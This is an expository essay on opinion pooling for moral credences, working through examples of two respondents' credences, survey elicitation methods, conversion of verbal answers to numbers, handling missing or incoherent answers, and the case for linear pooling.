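# Opinion Pooling Rules for Merging Many People's Moral Credences

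## Moral credences and what pooling them means

Opinion pooling combines several people's probabilities into one set of probabilities for the group. It is needed whenever people who disagree, with varying degrees of confidence, have to produce a single answer. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) opens with the example of three epidemiologists who are 20, 60 and 70 per cent sure that polio will be gone by 2030, and a policymaker who may need one summary of their views. The policymaker could average the three numbers, average them on some other scale, or give one epidemiologist more weight, and the answers would differ.

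Most of the theory developed around factual questions of this sort. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List 2014) mentions climate panels, juries and statisticians who merge the results of several studies. But people also hold moral opinions with more or less confidence, and ethics committees and legislatures still have to act. The difficulty peculiar to moral questions is that no public evidence will ever settle them. People who disagree about whether eating meat is wrong will never get a result that shows who came closest, as the epidemiologists will in the early 2030s.

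A moral credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person gives to a moral claim being correct. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, a book on how to act when one is unsure what morality requires, use such numbers without assuming that anyone's confidence is so exact. Fundamental moral claims, if true, are necessarily true, but people can still sensibly give them probabilities, because a credence measures a person's confidence. A mathematician can likewise be 80 per cent sure of an unproved theorem that is either necessarily true or necessarily false. Necessity does rule out a direct check by frequency. As MacAskill and his co-authors point out, nobody can count how often the moral claims that people call 80 per cent likely turn out true. There are at best indirect signs that a credence is wrong. For example, someone who is 99 per cent confident in utilitarianism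 (roughly, the view that the right act is the one that produces most well-being) and has switched to egalitarianism a year later was probably too confident.

### Two people and four moral worlds

Suppose Ana and Ben give their credences in two claims. Claim A is "eating factory-farmed meat is wrong", and claim B is "assisted dying on request is permissible". Ana gives each claim 0.8, and Ben gives each 0.2. Both treat A and B as unrelated, so if Ana became certain of A, her credence in B would stay at 0.8.

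Claim A and its denial form a partition, a list of mutually exclusive options that covers every possibility. Ana's credences in the two options are 0.8 and 0.2, and they have to add up to 1. A moral world is a complete set of answers to the moral questions under discussion. Two yes-or-no questions give four moral worlds. Ana treats the questions as unrelated, so her credence in a world is the product of her credences in its two answers.

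| Moral world | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A correct, B correct | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| A correct, B incorrect | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| A incorrect, B correct | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| A incorrect, B incorrect | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The credence in any claim is the sum over the worlds in which it holds. Ana's credence in A is 0.64 plus 0.16, or 0.8, and her credence in "A or B" is 0.96, against Ben's 0.36. The worlds therefore carry all the information, at a price: each further yes-or-no question doubles their number, and ten questions yield 1,024. Some combinations drop out because they contradict themselves. If a third claim were "helping someone to die is never permissible", it could not be correct together with B, and two of the eight combinations would go. (If moral truths are necessary, then strictly speaking only one of Ana's worlds is possible at all. The others are ways morality might be for all she knows,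 and that is enough for the arithmetic.)

The eight numbers in the table are the profile, the full set of credences that the respondents supply before pooling. A pooling rule is a function that takes a profile and returns one set of credences for the group. Many rules also require weights, non-negative numbers that set how much each respondent counts and sum to 1 unless stated otherwise. With weights of 0.75 for Ana and 0.25 for Ben, the weighted average credence in A is 0.65, compared with 0.5 under equal weights.

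It often helps to write a credence as odds or log-odds. The odds of a claim are its probability p divided by 1 minus p, so Ana's odds on A are 0.8 divided by 0.2, which is 4, and Ben's are 0.25. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, about 1.39 for Ana and −1.39 for Ben. A credence of 0.5 has log-odds of 0. The same difference in probability is a larger difference in log-odds near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the odds by 1.5, whereas moving from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies them by 11.

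Odds also make the effect of evidence easiest to see. The likelihood of a piece of evidence is how probable it is if a given moral world is the right one. Suppose an argument against factory farming survives a year of hostile scrutiny by philosophers, and Ana and Ben both give this a probability of 0.6 in the worlds where A is correct and 0.3 in the worlds where it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on evidence, then doubles the odds on A. Ana goes from 4 to 8, a credence of about 0.89, and Ben from 0.25 to 0.5, a credence of about 0.33. Dietrich and List assume throughout that people may start from different probabilities but agree about the likelihoods, and their model case is a series of coin tosses. That is a strong assumption in ethics. Ben may believe that arguments appealing to pity are equally likely to survive scrutiny whether or not they are sound,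 in which case the news should not change his credence.

### Headcounts, averages and the credence one ought to have

Surveys of moral opinion usually report the share of people who endorse a view. That share is neither the group's average credence in the view nor the credence a reasonable person should have in it.

The share of people who endorse a moral claim can differ widely from their average credence in it. Suppose that anyone with a credence above 0.5 in claim A counts as endorsing it. If sixty people out of a hundred have a credence of 0.55 and forty have 0.05, then 60 per cent endorse A, but the average credence is only 0.35. If instead forty have 0.95 and sixty have 0.45, only 40 per cent endorse A, but the average is 0.65. The share and the average are guaranteed to be equal only when everyone's credence is 0 or 1. Dietrich and List observe that yes-or-no judgements can be treated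 as probabilities limited to those two values, which is probably why the two quantities are so easy to confuse.

A case from the philosopher Alvin Goldman shows a further defect of headcounts. In the version that Elkin and Pettigrew discuss, twenty of a museum's hundred guards believe that Albert is planning a theft, another twenty believe it of Bernard and another twenty of Cecil. All sixty infer that some guard is planning a theft, so a majority believes that there is a thief, but each suspect has only twenty accusers. Jennifer Lackey, a critic of Goldman's account, objects that a group which believes whatever most of its members believe will conclude that there is a thief and also that it is none of the three. Averaging credences avoids this inconsistency. Suppose, to simplify, that each accuser is certain that his suspect is the only thief and that the other forty guards are certain there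 is none. The average credences are then 0.2 for each suspect and 0.4 for no theft, which add up to 1. Headcounts of moral beliefs can have the same problem, since sixty people may agree that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong while most of them reject each particular reason for thinking so.

The headcount and the average don't settle what credence an observer ought to have. If two people each have a credence of 0.9 in some claim, all of them endorse it and the average is 0.9, but the right credence for the observer depends on how they got there. If both started at 0.5 and then found separate, independent evidence, each person's evidence multiplies the odds by 9. An observer who also starts at 0.5 and trusts that evidence should multiply the odds by 81, which gives a credence of about 0.988. If both got to 0.9 by reading the same book, and the observer trusts their reading of it, 0.9 is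 about right, though it may even be too high. In the psychological research that MacAskill and colleagues cite, people who said they were 98 per cent certain of something were wrong about 30 per cent of the time, and the three philosophers see no reason to expect better calibration in ethics. The distinction is easy to miss with Ana and Ben because half of them endorse A, the average is 0.5, and an observer who has no view of her own and no reason to trust either of them more will plausibly end up at 0.5 as well.

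### What the pooled number is for

Dietrich and List argue that no pooling rule suits every purpose, and that the right choice depends on what the collective opinions are meant to be. They first ask whether the result is a compromise or a consensus. In a compromise, Ana keeps her 0.8 and uses the pooled 0.5 only when she speaks or acts for the group. In a consensus, she replaces her own 0.8 with 0.5.

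Consensus requires much more of her, and philosophers debate whether she owes it when she disagrees with peers (people with the same evidence and equal ability). David Christensen's standard example is a restaurant bill. Two friends work out each diner's share in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen holds that both should now give the two answers equal credence. Adam Elga generalises this into the "equal weight view". Lackey gives a counterexample in which a colleague insists that 2 + 2 is not 4, and the sensible response is to stop regarding him as a peer. Thomas Kelly has come to think that the right response depends on all the evidence in the case.

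Moral disagreement fits neither example well. The friends at the restaurant can rate each other's arithmetic without looking at this bill, and Christensen requires this kind of independent assessment. Ana has no comparable way to rate Ben. If she sets aside her own views on animals and on dying, she loses much of what she would use to judge his moral thinking. Even so, she can hardly dismiss him as she would dismiss a man who denies that 2 + 2 is 4. MacAskill and his co-authors seem right that where intelligent, well-read and reflective people disagree, very high confidence in one's own side is unreasonable. That gives Ana a reason to come down somewhat from 0.8, but not to go as far as 0.5. A group can therefore usually better defend its pooled credences on moral questions if it presents them as a compromise.

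Dietrich and List also ask whether the collective opinions should fairly represent what the members think or come as close as possible to the truth. The aim of fairness suggests equal weights, while the aim of truth suggests giving more competent people more weight and may call for a different rule altogether. On Dietrich and List's account, weighted averaging can be defended as a fair procedure but not on epistemic grounds, even when the weights follow competence. In ethics, it is also hard to tell who is competent. Philosophical training and consistency of judgement are possible measures, but all such measures are open to dispute, and Ana and Ben may each prefer the one that favours their own side. Somebody who cares only about truth may therefore also use equal weights, because they don't know who the better judge is.

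In political philosophy, Barrett and Schmidt's *Moral uncertainty and public justification* draws a similar contrast between theories of what an individual should do when unsure about morality and public reason liberalism. On the latter view, the state may act only if it can justify the action to all reasonable people. A pooled credence does not provide that justification. If weights of 0.75 and 0.25 yield a pooled credence of 0.65 in claim A, Ben learns something about the group but not why he should accept a ban on factory farming.

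The pooled credence should also depend on whether people's opinions rest only on information they all share or also on private information. If all the information is shared, any difference between two people comes from how they interpret it, and if everyone has arrived at 0.9, the group has no reason to hold any other credence. If each person has private evidence, unanimity at 0.9 can support a higher credence, as in the case of the two people who both started at 0.5.

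Moral opinions draw on both shared and private evidence. The main arguments are in print, but MacAskill and colleagues also count intuitions and life experience as moral evidence, and these vary from person to person. Ben may have nursed a father who asked to die and later changed his mind. In that case his 0.2 on assisted dying reflects evidence that Ana's 0.8 does not. On factory farming, the two may have read the same books and judged them differently. Their credences may therefore need to be pooled differently on the two claims, even if the numbers are the same. If they talk first, Ben can tell his story, and some of his private evidence becomes shared.

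People's moral intuitions may not be independent pieces of evidence, though. Dietrich and List warn that rules that multiply people's evidence together lose their justification when the private information is correlated, and people who share a religion or an upbringing very likely got their intuitions from the same source. Their agreement may therefore be much weaker evidence than agreement among people who formed their intuitions independently.

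### Where the rules come from

The founding papers had different purposes. Dietrich and List trace the weighted average of probabilities to a 1961 paper by the statistician Mervyn Stone, or even back to Laplace. Stone considered a group that must make a joint decision and whose members agree on the value of the possible outcomes but not on their probabilities. In 1964 Albert Madansky's RAND paper *Externally Bayesian Groups* introduced an axiom of group rationality, which requires the group's decisions to look to an outsider like those of a single person who reasons by Bayes' rule. DeGroot (1974) modelled how the members of a team might arrive at a probability distribution that they all accept, so his is a theory of consensus. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, took the position of a single decision-maker who treats experts' beliefs as evidence and updates on them. By 1986,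 when Genest and Zidek published their classic review, *Combining Probability Distributions*, there were enough proposals to require a taxonomy.

### Pooling credences and deciding what to do

Stone's assumption that the group agrees on what outcomes are worth fails when the disagreement is moral. Ana and Ben may agree on every fact about a canteen's chicken and still disagree about how bad it is to serve it. A pooled credence of 0.5 in claim A therefore does not determine whether the canteen should serve chicken. To decide that, one also needs a separate rule for action and needs to know how much is at stake if A is correct and how much if it is not.

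Two cases in MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's book show that a person should sometimes choose an option even when her credence that it is better than every alternative is low or zero. Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto, and would enjoy them equally. She finds it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral importance, but thinks it might have some. The risotto is better on one view and worse on neither, so she should order it, although she thinks the moral case for it is probably mistaken. In the other case, which they take from Frank Jackson, a doctor is 50 per cent sure that her patient has one condition and 50 per cent sure that he has another. Each of two drugs would cure him completely if he has one condition and kill him if he has the other. A third drug would almost cure him either way. She should surely prescribe the third, even though she knows it is not the best drug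 for whichever condition he has.

When moral theories allow comparisons of how right or wrong an option is, MacAskill and his co-authors propose maximising expected choiceworthiness, which averages those judgements across theories, weighted by one's credence in each. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) instead models the decision on a parliament. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop a bargaining approach that honours the idea of dividing resources among uses in proportion to one's credence in the theories that recommend them. They note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

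All of these rules start from the credences of a person or group, and none determines how a group should arrive at its credences. Ana and Ben could agree on equal weights and a pooled credence of 0.5 but disagree about expected choiceworthiness, or they could agree on how to act on a given credence but disagree about the weights. In the second case, each will be tempted to adjust the weights until the canteen serves what they want, but the resulting credence would no longer reflect what anyone thinks.

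## Asking people for moral credences

We took Ana's and Ben's credences as given. In practice, someone has to write the questions, choose the respondents and decide what form the answers take. These choices come before pooling, and each can change the group's credence.

### The claims and how finely to divide them

A questionnaire can ask about whole moral theories, such as utilitarianism, or about particular claims, such as claim A, that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. There are only a few theories, and a credence in each has consequences for many cases. But most people have never heard of them, and those who have may think that different theories suit different situations. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a proposal for aligning AI systems with human values, starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology (roughly, the view that duties limit what one may do for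 the sake of good results) and re-weights them for each action. When the context gives utilitarianism a weight of 0.1 and deontology a weight of 1, the credences become 0.13 and 0.87. If respondents think this way, their credences in theories are a poor guide to what they would say about a given case.

Particular claims are easier to understand, but they mix facts with values. In a dissertation on lay people's moral uncertainty, Theisen found two psychological dimensions that closely match the philosophers' distinction between uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about norms. Ana may give claim A 0.8 because she is 80 per cent sure that chickens suffer and has no doubt that it is wrong to make them suffer for a cheap meal. Someone else may also give it 0.8 because they are sure that chickens suffer and 80 per cent sure that the suffering matters. Beginning the question with "Suppose that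 chickens feel pain much as dogs do" removes most of the factual uncertainty.

If the survey does ask about theories, they have to form a partition, which usually requires a "none of these" option. How finely the partition divides the theories also affects the answers. In a 2005 paper on probability assessment, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed that people tend to start by giving every option an equal share and then adjust too little. A respondent without firm views who sees consequentialism (the family that includes utilitarianism), deontology and virtue ethics will drift towards a third for each. If the list instead contains two versions of consequentialism, their total will drift towards a half. One precaution is to randomly assign respondents to different divisions and compare the totals. The division can also matter during pooling, because geometric pooling may give a different answer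 when someone splits a theory in two.

### Whom to ask

A pool meant to represent a population fairly needs a sample of that population, while a pool meant to find the truth might favour people who have thought hard about the question. In practice, researchers often choose samples more for convenience. *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024), which compares language models with people, used 30 students from a prestigious Chinese university, on the assumption that students would be representative.

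That study also excluded anyone who answered certain control questions "incorrectly". In one of these, a prisoner asks a guard to keep quiet about his escape plan. This check catches careless respondents, but it also removes careful ones who sincerely side with the prisoner, and a survey of moral opinion should surely keep them. Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril (2024) used a better check in *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism*. They sometimes asked participants simply to move a marker to the right or left of the scale, and in their first study they excluded the 3.4 per cent who got this wrong.

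### Response formats

The most direct format is a percentage, which needs no conversion and lets anyone check whether a person's numbers add up. But it may be more precise than the opinion behind it, and an answer of 50 can mean "evenly balanced" or "no idea". *Opérationnaliser l'incertitude morale* (Jabarian, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes a survey of Americans, chose labels such as "rather likely" and "completely likely" over a continuous scale after preparatory workshops suggested that people saw no difference in meaning between precise probabilities. Labels are easier to choose between, but the analyst has to decide which number each one stands for.

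Jabarian also worded the question in several ways. One version is about how likely it is that the respondent's previous answer was right, and others are about her certainty in that answer, her ambivalent feelings, and difficulty. He matches these wordings with different philosophical accounts of what moral judgements are. The same person can answer them differently. For example, a daughter who agrees to end her father's life support may be certain that it is right and still feel deeply ambivalent. Only answers to the first wording can be read as moral credences without further theory.

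Betting odds are the traditional alternative in probability theory. If Ana regards 80p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if claim A is correct, her credence is 0.8 and her odds are 4 to 1. No one will ever pay out on a ticket for a moral claim, so the price is hypothetical, and some people will refuse to bet on abortion or torture at any price. A gentler method is to ask whether she would rather have a prize that depends on A being correct or one that depends on drawing a red ball from an urn, and to vary the share of red balls until she is indifferent. She still has to imagine an infallible judge who announces the moral truth, which is an odd request if she doubts that moral truth exists.

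Many surveys ask for a yes or no and then for a confidence rating. If the rating is the probability of being right, a "yes" at 0.9 is a credence of 0.9 and a "no" at 0.9 is a credence of 0.1, so the rating should never fall below 0.5. In practice, surveys rarely use a probability scale. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked 2,159 people for verdicts on two dilemmas each, drawn from 135 that had appeared on a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Participants rated their confidence on a four-point scale, and initially chose the top point in 2,394 of the 4,318 cases (about 55 per cent). An analyst who spreads the four points evenly from 0.5 to 1 would turn all of these answers into credences of 0 or 1, while one who takes the top point to mean 0.9 would turn them into credences of 0.1 or 0.9.

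The mistake is worse when the analyst aggregates confidence separately from the verdict. The study of Chinese students took the majority's choice as the final judgement and averaged the firmness scores of all respondents. Suppose sixteen of thirty people choose option A and fourteen choose B, each with a firmness equivalent to a credence of 0.9 in their choice. The summary would be "A, with firmness 0.9", although the average credence in A is only 0.53.

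A survey should collect respondents' credences before showing them anyone else's, or the pool will count some opinions twice. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants judged a dilemma, some of them then saw how Reddit users had split on it, without any arguments, and everyone answered again. In the control group, which did not see the split, 5.3 per cent of answers weakened, meaning that the person changed the verdict or lost confidence. The figure was 15.9 per cent among those who saw the split and 27.3 per cent among those who learned that they were in the minority.

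In repeated annotation, which is common in AI research, several people label the same case, and their answers are summarised as the share who chose a label or as an average rating. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) had three annotators judge 100 dilemmas. Pairs of annotators agreed on which action was preferable in roughly two thirds of cases, with a kappa of about 0.32 to 0.36 (kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree). A majority vote settled the disagreements, so a case decided by two to one got the same kind of label as a unanimous one. Keeping the shares would be better, though they would still leave out how confident each annotator was. Asking the same annotator again doesn't help much, since someone who is 60 per cent confident in an answer can reasonably give it every time.

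Annotators may also rate how acceptable an act is, which differs from how confident they are. For *MM-SCALE* (2026), a test of moral judgement in AI models that process images, three annotators normally rated each scenario from 1 to 5, and the models' target is the mean. A mean of 3 could come from three ratings of 3 or from ratings of 1, 3 and 5, so the benchmark also records the spread. Even unanimous ratings would not amount to a credence. In Over's *Understanding Moral Disagreement Through Data*, Americans rated the immorality of scenarios from 0 to 5, and 26 per cent of all ratings were at one of the two ends. A rating of 2.5 on that scale could come from someone certain that the act is moderately wrong or someone torn between "harmless" and "monstrous".

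Language models can now estimate confidence from what people have already written. Chen and colleagues used one to grade how confident Reddit commenters sounded, and its grades matched those of expert annotators fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). The material covered 54,827 judgements, far more than researchers could afford to collect by survey. But the grades measure how sure people sound when they judge strangers in public, which may differ from how sure they are.

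### Does moral confidence add up?

Pooling rules assume that people's answers behave like probabilities. Cohen and colleagues tested one part of this assumption, that credences in two exclusive and exhaustive options add up to 1. They compared moral judgements with beliefs, which should pass the test, and with desires, which need not. If someone knows that a hot drink will be either tea or coffee and believes to degree 0.7 that it will be tea, she must believe to degree 0.3 that it will be coffee, but she can want both very much.

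Participants moved a marker along an unnumbered scale from "not at all" to "very much", which the researchers converted to a range from 0 to 100. Each person rated only one of the two options in a dilemma. In a dilemma about refugees seeking to enter one's country, for example, the options were to let them in or to send them back. The researchers then added the average ratings of the two options and measured how far the sum was from 100. In the first study, with 389 participants and 76 dilemmas, the sums for beliefs were significantly closer to 100 than the sums for desires, and the importance of the dilemma made no difference.

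The second study randomly assigned 355 people to answer questions about beliefs, desires or moral judgements, with 20 dilemmas for each. For moral judgements, participants rated how appropriate an action was. According to the researchers, the Hebrew word used for "appropriate" has a more distinctly moral sense than its English translation. The average distance from 100 was 7.0 points for beliefs, 10.8 for moral judgements and 16.6 for desires. Moral judgements differed significantly from desires but not from beliefs. This does not prove that moral judgements are as additive as beliefs, and a direct test of their similarity was inconclusive. But when the researchers compared models, the data fitted about 9.6 times better if moral judgements resembled beliefs than if they resembled desires.

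If people want something to happen to the extent that they think it right, their desires should become more additive when the question is moral. The third study tested this with 717 participants and 21 moral dilemmas. Desires did become more additive, and the average desire for an option correlated with its average moral rating.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to pool moral credences, but they don't show that every respondent is coherent. If half the participants had given 80 to both options and the other half 20 to both, the averages would be 50 and 50, which sum to 100, although no individual's numbers do. The wording also means that some of the 10.8 points may reflect coherent opinions. Under the probability axioms, credences in "letting them in is right" and "letting them in is not right" must add up to 1. Credences in "letting them in is appropriate" and "sending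 them back is appropriate" must do so only if exactly one of the two is appropriate, and a person may think that both are, or neither.

The findings also matter to non-cognitivists, who hold that moral judgements express something other than beliefs in moral propositions, such as approval or desire. Michael Smith objected that moral judgements have two kinds of strength. People can be equally confident that lying to a friend for gain and killing an innocent person are wrong, yet think the killing far worse. Cognitivists can call the confidence a degree of belief, and how bad people think the act is a degree of wrongness. Some non-cognitivists reply that the confidence is a degree of belief in some non-moral proposition, for example about how to classify the act, so they can easily explain why it is additive. Others, such as Nicholas Makins, identify it with a feature of the desire itself,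 for instance how little it conflicts with the person's other desires, and they have to explain why such a feature should add up to 100. Both groups must also explain the third study's finding that people's desires in moral cases track this confidence. Cohen and colleagues present the findings as a challenge and do not claim that non-cognitivists cannot meet it.

### Rewards for honest answers

Scoring rules are a well-known way to encourage honest factual forecasts. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who reports p receives a penalty of (1 − p)² if the claim turns out true and p² if it turns out false. If her real credence is q, her expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected penalty is smallest when p equals q. With a real credence of 0.7, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she reports 0.7 and 0.30 if she reports 1. But the rule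 can be applied only once someone knows whether the claim is true, which never happens with moral claims. Scoring reports against an expert panel's verdict changes the question to what the panel will say. If Ana gives claim A 0.8 but thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that the panel will agree, her best report is 0.3.

One substitute is to check coherence. Researchers can ask for credences in A, its denial, and "A and B" at different points in a survey, then check that the first two sum to 1 and that "A and B" gets no more credence than A. These checks catch inattention and confusion but not dishonesty or bad judgement, because somebody who puts 0.99 on an absurd moral view and 0.01 on its denial passes.

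Peer-prediction methods reward people according to how their answers relate to the answers of others. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts how the others will answer. Part of her score depends on the accuracy of her prediction, and the rest on whether her own answer is more common than people predicted. Suppose 40 per cent say that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, when everybody predicted 25 per cent. For this second part, those who said so score the logarithm of 0.40 divided by 0.25, about 0.47, and the others score the logarithm of 0.60 divided by 0.75, about −0.22. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Each respondent then expects her real opinion to be more common than others predict,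 so she maximises her expected score by telling the truth.

The proof requires a large sample and respondents who start from the same assumptions about the population, and it shows only that honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest too. The shared assumptions may not hold for moral questions, because moral opinions often cluster in communities. A member of a small religious group may know exactly how rare her view is outside it, so her own opinion tells her nothing about the general population. The method also rewards only sincerity, so a sincere prejudice that is unexpectedly common earns a high score.

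### From "accept" and "lean towards" to a number

Some of the best data on moral opinion contain no probabilities. For the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked around 1,800 English-speaking philosophers 100 philosophical questions. Respondents could say, among other things, that they accepted a view, leaned towards it, leaned against it or rejected it. Anyone who wants credences from the survey has to assign a number to each of these answers.

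In an invented sample of a hundred philosophers, ten accept claim A, fifty lean towards it, ten lean against it and thirty reject it. The example assumes that everyone who picks the same phrase has the same credence, that the credences for "accept" and "reject" add up to 1, as do those for "lean towards" and "lean against", and that all hundred philosophers count equally.

| Conversion | Accept | Lean towards | Lean against | Reject | Average credence in A |
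|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Strong leaning | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Even spacing | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Weak leaning | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The same hundred answers can give an average credence above or below 0.5, depending on how the phrases are converted into numbers. Under the stated assumptions, if those who accept A have credence a and those who lean towards it have credence l, the average is 0.5 − 0.2(a − 0.5) + 0.4(l − 0.5). Here 0.2 is the surplus of rejecters over accepters, and 0.4 is the surplus of those who lean towards A over those who lean against it. If a is 0.95, the average reaches 0.5 when l is 0.725, and it is unclear whether philosophers who "lean towards" a view are more or less confident than that. If both surpluses were for A, or both against it, every conversion that ranks the phrases sensibly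 would put the average on the same side of 0.5.

The pooling rule determines which part of the conversion matters most. With weak leaning, raising "accept" from 0.95 to 0.99 and lowering "reject" to 0.01 moves the average credence only from 0.45 to 0.44. Geometric pooling, which averages log-odds for a single yes-or-no question, falls from 0.39 to 0.32 under the same change. The obvious remedy is to ask a random part of the sample for percentages as well as phrases and base the conversion on their answers. Without such data, it is more honest to report a range than a single figure.

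### Incoherent answers, zeros and ones

Conversion can also produce credences that don't sum to 1. Suppose a philosopher accepts consequentialism and leans against both deontology and virtue ethics, and these are the only three options. If we read her leaning as weak, her credences are 0.95, 0.40 and 0.40, which total 1.75. Dividing each by 1.75 leaves her with 0.54 in the theory she accepts. Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed in 2006 to replace incoherent answers with the closest coherent credences. If the measure of closeness is the sum of squared differences, this takes 0.25 off each number and leaves her with 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. The second result seems nearer to what she meant, but where possible it is better to show her the total and let her revise the numbers herself.

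Answers of exactly 0 or 1 are coherent but cause problems. By Bayes' rule, no evidence can change a credence of 0, and a single respondent's 0 for a moral world makes the geometric pool 0 for that world, however many others disagree. Extreme answers are also common on moral questions. In the second study by Cohen and colleagues, 19 per cent of moral ratings were at or around the ends of the scale, compared with 8 per cent of ratings of belief. Few people who choose the end of a scale mean that no argument could change their minds. A follow-up question can ask whether they mean "certain" or "as good as certain", and perhaps whether they would put their chance of error at one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

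Without a follow-up, analysts often replace 0 and 1 with values such as 0.01 and 0.99. This hardly affects a linear pool, the weighted average of the credences, because no one's number moves by more than 0.01. The choice matters much more for an average of log-odds, since 0.99 corresponds to 4.6 and 0.999 to 6.9. Someone who really means 0, perhaps for religious reasons, may also object to being assigned a doubt she doesn't have. A fixed list of permitted answers avoids 0 and 1, but if the group's credence must also come from the list, far fewer pooling rules are available, possibly only dictatorial ones.

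### Respondents with views on different claims

Long questionnaires tire people, so researchers often give each respondent only some of the questions. Credences taken from philosophers' publications have even more gaps. Suppose researchers are studying three views: that eating meat is always wrong, that it is wrong only if the meat is factory-farmed, and that it is never wrong. Ana gives a credence for each, but the researchers ask Ben only about the first two.

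| | Always wrong | Wrong only if factory-farmed | Never wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Ben | 0.05 | 0.15 | (not asked) |
| Average of the answers given, rescaled | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Closest coherent credences | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Ben's missing 0.80 filled in, then averaged | 0.175 | 0.325 | 0.50 |

The third option loses a lot of support in the rescaled average because nobody asked its strongest supporter about it. Osherson and Vardi designed their method for missing answers as well as incoherent ones, but it still gives that option only 0.35. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, argues for Extension Invariance, the principle that if a person's stated credences leave only one coherent way to fill the gaps, filling them must not change the pool. Ben's two answers commit him to 0.80 for the third option, so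 the last row is the right one. Pettigrew proves that the method of closest coherent credences violates the principle for every smoothly varying measure of distance.

He also gives an argument from accuracy, measured by squared distance from the truth. When two people may or may not state a credence that their other answers imply, filling in any missing credence and then pooling linearly is more accurate than Osherson and Vardi's method, on average over the possible patterns of missing answers. This holds whichever possible world is actual, so the argument applies in ethics even if nobody knows the right answer. It assumes that whether people answer a question doesn't depend on what they think about it. That assumption is safe when a computer assigns the questions at random, but much less safe when people skip questions that offend them.

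When people report only some of their credences, there are often many ways to fill in the rest. Suppose one respondent says only that her credence in consequentialism is 0.8, another says only that his credence in deontology is 0.8, and the third option is "neither". Pettigrew fills in each person's credences separately, choosing the least opinionated ones that fit their answers and evidence. These are the credences with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. Each person's remaining 0.2 is split into 0.1 and 0.1, and a linear pool then gives 0.45 to consequentialism, 0.45 to deontology and 0.10 to "neither". One rival method gives "neither" 0 and another gives it 0.2. Pettigrew considers both figures too extreme, because neither person's answers imply them.

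He is cautious because he thinks whoever speaks for others should not attribute opinions to them that they haven't expressed. He has in mind groups that count as agents in their own right, such as a scientific paper's co-authors or a company in court. He finds the same approach plausible for merely summarizing individual opinions but leaves the argument to future work. The result also depends on how the options are divided. Splitting "neither" into virtue ethics and everything else spreads each person's 0.2 over three options and raises the pooled credence in "neither" from 0.10 to 0.13, although nobody has changed their mind.

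Pettigrew acknowledges that people who come across a new possibility may revise all their other credences, but he replies that Extension Invariance concerns what their stated opinions commit them to, not what they might think later. That is a good answer if the goal is to summarize existing opinion fairly. A group that wants its credences to be as close to the truth as possible has more reason to explain virtue ethics to the two respondents and ask them again.

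## Averaging the credences: linear pooling

Linear pooling gives the group the weighted average of its members' credences. If n respondents have credences P₁(A) to Pₙ(A) in a claim A and weights w₁ to wₙ, the pooled credence is

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A).

This formula produced the earlier figures for claim A (eating factory-farmed meat is wrong), which were 0.5 with equal weights and 0.65 with weights of 0.75 for Ana and 0.25 for Ben. If Ana gets a weight of 1, the formula returns her credences whatever Ben's are, so a dictatorial rule is a special case of linear pooling.

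The formula also works for the four moral worlds that arise from claim A and claim B (assisted dying on request is permissible).

| Moral world | Ana | Ben | Equal weights | Ana 0.75, Ben 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct, B correct | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| A correct, B incorrect | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| A incorrect, B correct | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| A incorrect, B incorrect | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

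Each column sums to 1, and the credences in the worlds match the credences in the claims. In the last column, A's credence is 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65, as before. Wagner (2014) points out in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling* that other kinds of average lack these properties. The geometric mean of Ana's and Ben's credences is 0.16 in every world, and four times 0.16 is only 0.64, so the results need rescaling. A drawback of linear pooling is that it can make the claims related even though they are unrelated for both Ana and Ben. The equal-weights pool gives "A and B" 0.34 instead of 0.25.

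### Why only averages qualify

The usual case for averaging begins with two requirements. Eventwise independence means that the pooled credence in a claim depends only on the respondents' credences in that claim. Unanimity preservation means that if all respondents hold identical credences, the pool holds them too. János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981, showed that with three or more worlds only linear rules satisfy both. They used a slightly different unanimity condition, which requires the pooled credence in a claim to be 0 if every respondent's credence in it is 0. The result is surprising because eventwise independence seems to allow almost any formula, and a different one for each claim.

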